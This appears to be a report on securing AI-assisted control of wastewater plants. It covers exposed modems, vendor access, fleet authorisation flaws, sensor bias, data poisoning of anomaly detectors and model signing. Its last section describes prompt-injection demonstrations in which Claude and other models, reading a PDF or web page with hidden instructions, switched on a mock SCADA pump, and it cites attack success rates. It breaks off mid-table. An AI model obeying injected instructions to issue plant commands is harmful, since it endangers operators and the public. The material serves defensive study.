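Even a utility with a good security programme can miss a modem. In its alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that attackers were reaching PLCs through cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed, and that may not appear in the plant's documents or routine scans. For example, a contractor may fit a modem to get a pump running and leave it in the cabinet after the job ends. The utility's scanner misses it because it checks only the utility's own addresses, and the modem's address belongs to the telephone company.

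An intruder who gets in through a cellular modem bypasses the office firewall and can sometimes reach many sites. Forescout reports that the affected equipment in Plymouth, Minnesota, comprised two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, all on cellular links. The modem itself can also become a foothold. Federal agencies describe one case in which the attackers used remote-access software on the victim's modems. If staff cleaned the PLC but not the modems, those attackers would still have access.

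A private cellular network removes the exposure, because devices on it have no address that the public internet can reach. The modem still needs updates, a strong login and an administration page closed to outsiders. Finding the modems involves opening the cabinets, checking the SIM-card bills and asking every vendor in writing what it has installed. An AI vendor can do this when it surveys a plant before installation, and it should add its own modem to the list.

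### Remote access for vendors

An integrator wants a permanent connection because its contract promises quick repairs, and an AI vendor wants one because its model receives readings and sends setpoints. Both connections tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. The federal agencies note that some service providers depend on internet links to maintain equipment and may not be fully aware of the current attacks. The agencies advise operators to raise this with their providers directly.

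Someone who steals a vendor's credentials gets the vendor's access, which often includes the right to change programs. The operator can limit this with a gateway it controls, where each vendor employee has a named account, logs in with a second factor, and can reach only the equipment needed for the job, during the hours needed. The AI's regular traffic needs a narrower path that carries readings out and setpoints in but cannot carry a new PLC program.

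The data a vendor stores also matters. On 31 July 2026, Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that supplies controllers for wastewater treatment, discovered a breach of its systems. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a ransomware group had posted what it described as nearly 850,000 of the company's files. According to The Jerusalem Post, a co-owner told reporters that the files contained no customer passwords, because customers keep their own, and that the FBI had called the breach opportunistic. These are the company's statements about its own breach, but the design he describes is the right one because thieves cannot take passwords from a supplier that doesn't have them. Customers still had some reason to worry because Censys had found about 200 Micro-Comm systems reachable from the internet.

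### One design at many customers

Integrators reuse their designs. A firm that has successfully connected one lift station will buy the same modem for the next customer, copy the settings and perhaps keep the same password so that its technicians can remember it. Reuse gives small utilities a tested design they can afford.

Customers who share an installer also get its mistakes, and an intruder who gets through one customer's modem can repeat the steps at the next. The FBI and EPA raised this possibility after finding similar setups among the July victims, but they did not publish how many shared an installer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the campaign's spread this explains.

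Different passwords at each site would slow the intruder down but would not correct a modem that forwards traffic to the PLC without requiring a password. The integrator has to fix the design and then apply the fix at every site. This requires a list of which customers have which version, and many firms will not have kept one. Forescout recommends auditing the shared configuration at every client site. A utility that hears of an attack on a neighbour can sensibly start by checking whether they have the same integrator.

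### Identity and permission in a fleet service

When sites share a copied design, an attacker must still break into each one separately. Compromising a fleet service can make that unnecessary, because the service is already connected to every customer. Taking a PLC off the public internet and connecting it to a vendor's cloud removes its direct exposure, but the plant then depends on how well the cloud service separates its customers.

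A fleet service controls access to machines with two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually from a password or a token, which is a piece of data that the service issues after login and accepts as proof of identity. Authorisation determines which machines that person or program may read from or command. A hotel that checks every guest's passport but gives them all cards that open every room has authentication without authorisation. Stronger passwords would not fix missing authorisation, and neither would encryption, which only protects messages on their way to and from the service.

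### DJI's robot vacuums

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

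The same credentials gave him live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data from strangers' homes, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DroneXL (2026) adds that his program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes, and that some of DJI's portable power stations showed up because they used the same servers. The server confirmed that his token was genuine but never checked which vacuums it belonged to, so he got access without stealing or guessing anything.

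DJI responded that its connections had always been encrypted. This was true, but encryption in transit did not protect the messages from Azdoufal because the server was delivering them to him in readable form.

DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, and it issued automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the vulnerability. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data, including the journalist's review unit. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers, and at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February. A plant operator given a similar assurance should ask whether the vendor has tested the fix from an ordinary customer's account, on every server.

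### Pudu's service robots

Pudu Robotics makes robots that carry food in restaurants, deliver medicine in hospitals and clean floors. On 12 August 2025, a security researcher found the same gap in its management service. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports that the service checked for a valid token but not for ownership of the robot. Any account holder could see other customers' robots, send them somewhere else or change their settings. Most of the documented harm in the DJI case was to privacy, but this gap could have let a stranger move machines near hospital patients.

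The researcher wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams that day and to more than 50 employees on 21 August, but got no answer. The researcher then contacted large customers, including a Japanese group with over 7,000 restaurants. Pudu replied within 48 hours and had fixed the service two days later. The episode took at most 17 days, since the researcher published the story on 29 August. The researcher accused the company of acting only once its revenue was at risk.

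On 3 September, after a call with Pudu, the researcher withdrew that accusation. Pudu had not received the first emails to sales and support, had started work as soon as it saw the report through another channel, and had waited to reply until the fix was ready. It is unclear which message got through. The robots remained open to misuse while the report went unread. Pudu has since set up a dedicated address for security reports. A vendor with 40 sewage plants needs such an address, and a named person to read it at weekends, before the first installation.

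### Does the pattern recur?

In September 2025, researchers disclosed that several models of Unitree's walking robots contained identical built-in encryption keys, so a key taken from one robot worked on the others. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that a compromised robot could take over others within Bluetooth range without a cloud service. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. DJI and Pudu could repair the permission checks on their own servers, but a key built into a robot stays there until that robot gets new software.

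Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that Yarbo's robotic lawnmowers and snow blowers all had the same administrator password, and that their messaging was so weakly protected that access to one device gave access to the fleet. TechSpot puts the number of visible devices at around 11,000. WFMD reported that Yarbo accepted the core findings and began releasing fixes. Removing the shared password was not enough, however. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, notes that without permission checks for each device, a single compromised customer login could still give access to the whole fleet.

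According to TechSpot, the researcher could also restart a Yarbo machine after its owner had triggered the emergency stop, so the stop was not a true interlock.

Four cases don't show how common the fault is among companies that sell AI to sewage works. A robotics security specialist told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Outside researchers are unlikely to buy an aeration control service to test, so they have probably examined such services much less. The lack of published flaws in these services is therefore weak evidence that they are secure.

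### One stolen credential at the invented vendor

The vendor in the running example has to decide what its credentials can open. Suppose a gateway computer at each of the 40 plants stores a credential for the fleet service, and that a thief has a 1% chance per year of stealing it from any one plant, independently of the others. The chance that at least one plant loses its credential within a year is

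$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

This is the same whether the vendor issues one credential for the whole fleet or a separate one for each plant, but the consequences are very different.

| | One credential valid for all 40 plants | A separate credential for each plant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 33% | 33% |
| Plants within reach after one theft | 40 | 1 |
| Average number of plants exposed per year | 13.2 | 0.4 |
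| Setpoint decisions per day within reach | 11,520 | 288 |
| Plants that lose the AI when the vendor cancels the credential | 40 | 1 |

The 1% is made up, but the ratio between the two averages stays large for any small probability. The last row matters in an emergency because a vendor that must disconnect 40 customers to stop one thief will hesitate.

A thief with the shared credential could set the oxygen target to the permitted minimum of 1.0 mg/L at all 40 plants during the morning peak, and ammonia would start to rise at all of them at once. Each operator would see a problem at one plant, while the vendor would see every plant change together and might well blame its latest software update. If the thief could reach only one plant, the vendor's engineers could compare it with the other 39 and would have only one site to help.

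Separate credentials protect much less if the vendor keeps all 40 in one file on an engineer's laptop. They also don't stop an intruder who takes over the central service. The vendor can reduce this risk by restricting each engineer's account to the plants that person is working on and by requiring a second person to approve any command to the whole fleet.

Systems should check permission to read separately from permission to command. A support engineer who needs to look at oxygen trends does not need to change setpoints. Read access also carries risk, since the AI agents in PLCBench did better when they could see more of the process.

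The vendor can test most of this in an afternoon. Its staff use one test plant's credential to try to read from a second test plant and then to send it a setpoint. The service should refuse both requests. The staff should repeat the test on every server after each update, and the operator should ask to see the results before allowing the AI to control the blowers.

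## False sensor readings, contaminated training data and altered models

A fleet service can check every login correctly and still send a harmful setpoint if an attacker has tampered with the AI model that calculates it or with the model's data. The attacker can falsify the sensor readings the model uses, corrupt its training data, or change the model file or the software around it. Each attack can leave a basin short of air, but they need different repairs, so cleaning a probe does not fix a badly trained model. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from simulations and a small research plant.

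### An oxygen probe that reads 0.5 too high

Suppose the probe in one of the running example's basins reads 0.5 mg/L more than the water contains, and the setpoint is 2.0. When the error first appears, the display shows 2.5, so the PLC slows the blowers until the display shows 2.0 again. If $x$ is the true oxygen level, $b$ the probe's error and $r$ the setpoint, the PLC adjusts the air until

$$x + b = r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = r - b = 2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

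The display will keep showing what the operator expects, because the control loop keeps the oxygen reading at its target. An alarm on that reading therefore won't help. If the error builds up gradually, the display may hardly move from 2.0.

The error does leave traces in other measurements. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) describes the same effect in building ventilation, citing a simulation in which a room sensor read 2 °C too high and the anomaly appeared in the position of the cooling valve instead of the temperature reading. In an aeration basin, the equivalent traces would be less airflow than usual for the load and, later, more ammonia in the treated water. Neither proves that the probe is wrong, since a light load also needs less air and cold water also slows ammonia removal.

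A second probe in the same water makes the error much easier to detect. It reads 1.5, as does a hand-held meter, because the PLC is not adjusting the blowers to keep either of them at 2.0. *Dissolved Oxygen Monitor Offers 'AutoClean' and 'AutoVerify' to Reduce Sensor Fouling*, a product page from the instrument maker Process Instruments, describes a British sewage works that compares its submerged probe with hand-held measurements at regular intervals. If two instruments disagree, staff know that at least one is wrong, and a freshly calibrated meter can usually show which.

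Comparing two identical probes can miss a fault if both develop it at once. *Characterizing long-term wear and tear of ion-selective pH sensors* reports that pH sensors left in treated wastewater developed similar faults at the same time and with similar intensity. Oxygen probes may age differently, but it's safer to use a second probe that works on another principle, or at least to clean the two probes on different days.

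If both probes report through the same PLC, an intruder who controls it can falsify both readings. An operator who takes the second reading with a handheld meter in the basin and writes it down avoids the network. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

A confirmed error of 0.5 mg/L is not in itself a sign of an attack, because ordinary biofilm growth can cause an error twice as large. Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, report that an optical oxygen sensor read about 1 mg/L too high after 14 days of biofilm growth with only automatic air cleaning. An electrochemical sensor read about 1 mg/L too low after roughly a month without manual cleaning.

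### When the AI chooses the setpoint

With a fixed setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, the oxygen level in the basin is off by no more than the probe's error. In the running example, however, the AI can lower the setpoint to 1.0. If the probe reads 0.5 mg/L too high, the display would then show 1.0 while the water held 0.5. With an error of 1 mg/L, the water would hold almost no oxygen. A limit on the setpoint limits only the displayed value, so whoever chooses that limit has to allow for the probe's likely error.

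An AI that also receives ammonia readings may partly correct the fault. As ammonia rises, the AI raises the setpoint, and when the sensor shows 2.5, the actual level in the basin is back at 2.0. Samuelsson and colleagues expected this kind of correction in their simulation of part of the Henriksdal sewage works in Stockholm, but limits on the setpoint restricted it. A setpoint that stays at its maximum for longer than usual is a good reason to check the sensor with the hand-held meter.

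A false ammonia reading can do more damage because it directly affects the choice of oxygen setpoint. The simulated plant used a conventional controller that varied this setpoint between 1.0 and 3.8 mg/L to hold ammonia at 1 mg/L. If the ammonia sensor reads 1 mg/L too high, the real target becomes zero, and the blowers run hard to reach it. Using a regression model, the researchers estimated that this error would reduce energy efficiency by about 25%, more than they would expect this type of control to save. (The paper's abstract attributes the loss to a sensor that reads too low, but its detailed explanation fits one that reads too high.) Over a year at this plant, which can treat the sewage of 750,000 people, the extra electricity would cost as much as employing eight full-time instrument technicians.

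If an ammonia sensor reads too low, the controller instead cuts the air, and more ammonia leaves the plant. The oxygen probe may still be accurate, so a hand-held oxygen measurement would match the display and reassure staff. Staff therefore need an independent check on every reading that strongly influences the model, including readings of variables the model does not control.

An attacker needs access to the sensor, or to some point on the path from the sensor to the model, to falsify a reading. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) covers both physical tampering and remote falsification over the network. A locked cabinet helps prevent physical tampering at an unstaffed pumping station. The gateways, separate accounts and narrow permissions that protect the PLC also defend against falsification over the network.

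An intruder might also change only the copy of the data that goes to the model. The display, the hand-held meter and the PLC would then agree, and only the AI's choice of setpoint would be wrong. The vendor can detect this by logging each input as the model received it and comparing the log with the PLC's values.

### SWaT, a water plant for experiments

Researchers can't falsify readings at a plant that serves a town, so many use SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed. *NoiSense* (2017) describes it as a fully working, scaled-down treatment plant that produces 5 gallons (19 litres) of filtered water a minute. It has six stages, each with its own PLC. Researchers have attacked it and recorded the results. *Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a public SWaT dataset that records 51 sensor and actuator values every second.

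*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an attack on SWaT in which the PLC received a constant level reading for the first tank while the tank was emptying. If the attack had continued, the pump could have run without water and overheated. The PLC's program was working as designed. A float switch that cuts the pump's power at low water would prevent the damage even if the level reading was false.

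The constant level was plausible on its own but didn't match the flow out of the tank. Joshi and colleagues concentrate on attacks of this sort, in which each reading looks reasonable but the readings contradict one another. Much SWaT research tries to catch such attacks with anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Because these detectors depend on training data, attackers can target them with data poisoning, corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly.

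### How contaminated data affects a plant

Data poisoning requires access to the historian, an exported file, an engineer's workstation or the vendor's data store, but not necessarily to the running plant. If someone lowered the ammonia values recorded during a year of morning peaks, a model trained on this history could learn that 1.0 mg/L of oxygen is enough at 7 a.m. The basin would then get too little air each morning, even if every probe were accurate and the model file were exactly the one the vendor built. The fault would remain until the vendor retrained the model on sound data.

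Some models retrain regularly on live data to keep up with drift, which gives attackers another way to corrupt them. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied detectors of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). An attacker who can falsify live readings can gradually change what such a detector accepts as normal, without access to any stored file. A vendor can hold new data back until an engineer has reviewed it, but the model then adapts more slowly.

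An engineer can contaminate training data by accident, for example by exporting a month of "normal" data without knowing that someone was tampering with a sensor on one afternoon that month.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated SWaT data

In August 2026, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much such contamination harms detection. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on records of normal SWaT operation and then repeated the training with contaminated records. They used three kinds of contamination:

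- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones, as if someone had failed to label them.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal state.
- Feature noise added small random errors to some of the normal records.

The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The researchers ran each test three times with different random seeds, giving 33 clean runs and 396 contaminated ones. They set each detector's alarm threshold on uncontaminated data and measured its performance on other uncontaminated data, so that any drop in performance came from the contaminated training data.

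They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of attack records caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The last column of the table subtracts each detector's largest fall from its clean score.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest fall | F1 after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
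| LSTM-AE | How well a neural network reconstructs 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| LOF | How crowded the nearby training records are | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| AE | How well a neural network reconstructs one record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
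| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal records | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | Fit to the main patterns shared by all variables | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| HBOS | How rare each variable's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of normal records | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| IForest | How easily random splits isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

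The five detectors that scored highest on clean data also had the five largest drops in score. Random injection did the most harm overall. Even at 1%, equivalent to about 14 minutes in a day of records, it reduced LOF's score from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN's from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD's from 0.874 to 0.305 and LSTM-AE's from 0.881 to 0.440. AE's score declined more gradually and was lowest at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at low levels, but it greatly reduced the scores of LOF, KNN and ABOD as the amount increased.

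Some methods, such as KNN, are very sensitive to mislabelled training data. KNN treats a reading as suspicious if its fifth-nearest training record is far away, so a handful of attack records mislabelled as normal can make a similar attack look normal. PCA and HBOS are less sensitive because they summarise the training data as a whole, and a small share of bad records barely changes the summary.

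Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the researchers tested only random noise at one strength. They did not test a steady error in one direction, such as a probe that always reads 0.5 too high. The result is therefore only weak evidence that false readings in the training data do little harm.

Contaminated training data did not reduce IForest's performance, but IForest missed 42% of attack records even after clean training, compared with 31% for PCA and 14% for LOF. These percentages refer to individual records, so a detector that misses 31% of them may still detect most attacks at some point. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and SVM as a compromise between accuracy, stability and training time. That seems right for a vendor who can't vouch for old plant data. If the data is well protected, the better scores of LSTM-AE or LOF after clean training may justify the risk of contamination.

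The size of the falls is somewhat uncertain. For every detector except LSTM-AE, the researchers divided the records at random, so one of two records taken a second apart could land in the training data and the other in the test data. An attack record injected into the training data could then be nearly identical to one in the test data, which probably exaggerates the damage to detectors that compare nearby records. The researchers also tuned the detectors unequally. They tried 426 configurations of AE and 216 of LSTM-AE and chose the final ones partly for their resistance to contamination, although LSTM-AE still lost half its score. Most of the other detectors kept their default settings or something close to them.

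### From SWaT to a working plant

SWaT doses and filters water, but it has no aeration basin, where bacteria respond over days. A sewage works is also subject to storms, seasonal changes, dirty probes and long gaps in its data. A detector that works on contaminated SWaT records may do much worse there, or give so many false alarms that staff ignore it. Ozbek and colleagues also had labelled attack data for setting their alarm thresholds, and most plants have no such data.

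Their study covers only detectors, so it doesn't measure how far a contaminated control model would lower the oxygen setpoint. A drop in a detector's F1 score can't be converted into an amount of ammonia.

Scores from different SWaT studies are hard to compare. The scores Joshi and colleagues collected range from about 0.75 to 0.98, but the studies used different numbers of variables and looked for different things. Joshi and colleagues' own detector scored about 0.98 on labels derived from simple process rules instead of the dataset's attack labels. A vendor that advertises a SWaT score should also show results on the buyer's own records. The vendor could repeat the contamination test on those records by mislabelling a few known faults as normal and checking whether the detector still catches similar ones.

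### Protecting the training data

The most direct protection is to store training data separately from the historian that staff and software use every day. The training store should have its own accounts and should accept new records without allowing changes to old ones. If an intruder later alters records in the historian, comparing the two will reveal the change. This comparison will not detect readings that were already false when the store received them. CISA advises operators to know where their training data is and to keep it under their own control. If a cloud vendor holds the data, the contract needs a clause that clearly gives the operator that control.

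A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single reading changes the hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether two copies of the data match. A historian adds readings every minute, so its hash keeps changing, and the vendor has to save a fixed copy of each export before training and calculate the hash of that copy. The hash must be stored where an intruder in the data store can't reach it, or the intruder can replace both the file and the hash.

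A provenance record documents where the data came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the aeration model, it would name the plant, probe and dates, list the calibrations, and distinguish measured values from those that software filled in. The NSA recommends tracking provenance and digitally signing trusted revisions of the data. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, a summary of the same international guidance, adds that the provenance database should carry a cryptographic signature.

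Suppose staff discover in June that a probe at plant 17 has read too high since March. If provenance records show which readings each model was trained on, the vendor can find every affected model, including any at the other 39 plants. Otherwise, it may have to treat all the fleet's models as suspect. The records also need to include hand-held checks and calibration results, because even a falsified reading can have a complete record of origin.

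### Altered model files and software

To replace a model, an attacker needs write access to the vendor's model store, the vendor's update system or the plant's gateway computer. The attacker doesn't need access to sensors or training data. The replacement could output oxygen setpoints that are too low, and if it came through the fleet service, it could reach all 40 plants in one update.

The model file needs protection, and so does the software that converts units, fills gaps and adjusts the scale of readings before they reach the model. If someone changes that software to add 0.5 to every oxygen reading, the model receives false readings even though the probes and the model file are sound. The vendor should therefore sign one package containing the model, the software that prepares its readings, the scaling values and the setpoint limits.

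The vendor signs the package by calculating its hash and processing the hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. The gateway checks the result with the matching public key. If even one character in the package has changed, the check fails, and the gateway should refuse the package, keep the previous version and alert the operator and the vendor. It should repeat the check whenever the software starts, because someone could alter the files after installation.

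According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. A signature on a model gives the same assurance, so the signature is valid even if the model was trained on poisoned data or an insider altered it before signing. Testing is needed to check whether the model chooses safe setpoints.

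Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, so the key should be on separate hardware, and its use should require a second person's approval. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the gateway also needs to check the version number. An intruder who fully controls the gateway can disable both the signature check and the version check. The operator can guard against this by occasionally copying the package to another computer and comparing its hash with one the vendor supplied separately.

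If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the operator has no model file to check but can ask the vendor to log the model's hash with every setpoint. This relies on the vendor's honesty and the security of its logs, but it lets investigators establish which model produced a given setpoint.

### Component lists for AI software

A vendor's package usually contains much software that the vendor did not write. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components and their versions. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used component, an operator with a good SBOM can find out within minutes whether the aeration software contains that component.

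Ordinary component lists leave out much of what matters about AI systems. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026, in English) proposes additional entries, including the model's name, version, producer and hash, the models it was derived from, and the hash and provenance of each training dataset. Other entries cover data flows, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The guidance is voluntary, and it warns that a component list is not enough by itself and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

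Under CISA's general rules for software, every new version should come with a new list, and the list's author should state whether a missing entry is unknown or deliberately withheld. An operator could negotiate for withheld information about training data, but "unknown" means the vendor can't trace the data. CISA acknowledges that cloud services change so often that a new list for each change might overwhelm both providers and customers. A reasonable minimum for an AI vendor is a new list for each new model and for each change to the software that sends setpoints.

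A complete list can still omit things an operator needs to know. CISA's rules don't require a list to include files that are not code. Configuration files are optional, and the oxygen limits of 1.0 and 3.0 could be in one. The G7 group also considered an entry for an AI system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided not to include it. The operator should keep its own record of the limits in force at each plant and whether the AI there can change setpoints or only recommend them.

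## Language-model assistants that can reach plant controls

An attacker who can't log in to a plant, falsify a probe's readings or replace a model file may still be able to send the plant a document. The assistant in the running example answers operators' questions by reading manuals, maintenance tickets, emails and alarm text, and outsiders write much of that material. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. Unlike the Monterrey intruder, who used Claude, an attacker using prompt injection exploits the assistant that the utility's own staff use.

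### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

A PLC keeps its program separate from its readings, so an oxygen reading of 1.6 can speed up a blower but can't change the program. A language model lacks this separation because the software around it joins the vendor's standing instructions, the operator's question and the pages of the manual into a single text, which the model continues. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight, but neither guarantees that it will, so it may follow an instruction that appears in the manual. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

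Telling the model to ignore all instructions in documents would make it useless, because manuals consist largely of instructions. When an operator asks how to service a blower, the model has to relay the instruction to turn the power off first without carrying it out. For every sentence it reads, the model has to distinguish between relaying an instruction and acting on it.

A language model can mislead people with text alone, but it needs tools to do anything else, such as move a valve. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a request in the right format. One tool might open a file, another might send an email, and a third might write a setpoint. The same injected sentence is therefore more dangerous when the assistant can write setpoints than when it can only open files.

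### Three levels of access

In the most limited design, the assistant reads only exported data. Staff or a one-way link copy manuals, tickets and historian records to a separate store, and the assistant has no connection back into the plant. An injected instruction can still distort its answers, and people may act on them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines this risk for language models that turn industrial documents into compliance paperwork, where a falsified value can carry over into later technical work. The assistant also shouldn't be able to send email or open web pages, because an injected instruction could then make it send the plant's network diagrams to an outsider.

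In the second design, the assistant drafts a change, which waits in a queue until a person approves it. A separate program then sends the command. That program has to enforce the approval step, because a user can often switch it off if the chat software enforces it.

The third design lets the assistant write directly to SCADA or the controllers. A lone operator on a night shift might like to type a request and have it carried out. The benefit is small for an aeration vendor, because the aeration model already adjusts the oxygen setpoint.

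### The SCADA mock-up of July 2025

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet, demonstrated the third design's weakness in July 2025. The researcher installed a free, community-made connector that gives an AI program read and write access to WinCC, a SCADA product from Siemens. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to tools. The researcher connected it to a simple, self-built imitation of WinCC that did not control a real plant.

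In the scenario, an engineer uses Claude for SCADA work and everyday office tasks. The engineer receives an email with a PDF attached and asks Claude to summarise the PDF. It looks like a request for a pay rise but also contains instructions a human reader can't see. Claude summarised the letter and then sent the command to switch on a pump.

The chat program would normally have asked for permission first, but the scenario assumed that the engineer, tired of such questions, had earlier clicked "always accept" for this kind of request. The weakness was having a stranger's email and a working pump command in the same conversation. The researcher found no bug in the connector itself. A read-only connector or a separate assistant for email would have prevented the result.

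The damaged machines in the researcher's story are fictional. A real SCADA system might have rejected the write, or an interlock might have kept the pump off. The demonstration shows one successful conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, and gives no success rate.

In a follow-up, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the researcher built a small agent with a mock SCADA system and asked it to fetch a web page containing hidden instructions. All six models tested, from a small one running on a laptop to GPT-5, switched on the mock system's pump, even though the write tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The same hidden text worked on the four smallest models, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 each required text written for them. Because the agent had no approval step and the researcher kept trying until something worked, the result shows that the attack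 was possible but doesn't measure how likely it was. The researcher recommended removing every write tool from the connector and also blocking such writes in the SCADA system itself.

### How often attacks succeed on current models

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's October figures for the model, which are 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to attacks hidden in outside content. The second figure matters more for a plant assistant, because its operators have little reason to attack it themselves.

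An attacker can send more than one document, so the chance that at least one works is higher than the 2.87% failure rate for a single document. If each document had an independent 2.87% chance of working, ten would give the attacker a 25% chance of at least one success, and 24 would give about 50%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are probably too high. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen, without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. In a restricted coding task, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. None of these figures comes from an assistant at a plant.

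Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming tool. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. A researcher who then designed an attack for that specific check succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. A vendor that quotes a rate of zero should be able to say who attacked the system and whether the attackers could adapt to its defences.

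In a public contest described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 8,000 of these attacks, or about 3%, succeeded. *INFUSE* also tested 19 models on computing tasks in which they could run any command. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, from 3.2% for the best model to 41.9% for the worst. The models almost never openly refused, so a vendor can't detect attacks by counting refusals.

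In November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model in a contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with rates from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model. These rates cover both injection and jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its rules, so they don't measure injection alone. The wide range suggests that a vendor's choice of model matters, and that switching models to save money could weaken the assistant's security without the operator seeing any change.

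### Training, warnings and filters

Developers train models against simulated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses and make its models more robust. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of this attacker's direct attempts, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that agents process. Training helps a good deal and requires no effort from the plant, but neither the vendor nor the operator can predict which attacks will still succeed.

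A vendor can also put a warning in the model's standing instructions or use a filter, a second program that checks text for injected instructions before the model reads it. Nguyen and colleagues tested both against a set of especially successful attacks, 58.2% of which worked without a defence. Existing filters reduced the success rate only to about 44%, perhaps because they were designed to catch harmful chat messages rather than instructions buried in files. Stronger standing instructions reduced it to 14.3%, but some models then did their ordinary work less well.

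### Tests with a setpoint tool

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for plant controls. Its agents had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including one that changes setpoints. The researchers planted instructions in material the agent had to read and recorded whether the attacker's action went through. They used two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and ran 156 attacks against each combination of model and defence.

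Some defences acted on the text or the model. Others were fixed checks, ordinary programs that examine each command after the model proposes it and before it runs. The last two columns of the table give the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Tasks completed, 1.5B | Tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
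| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the instructions | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
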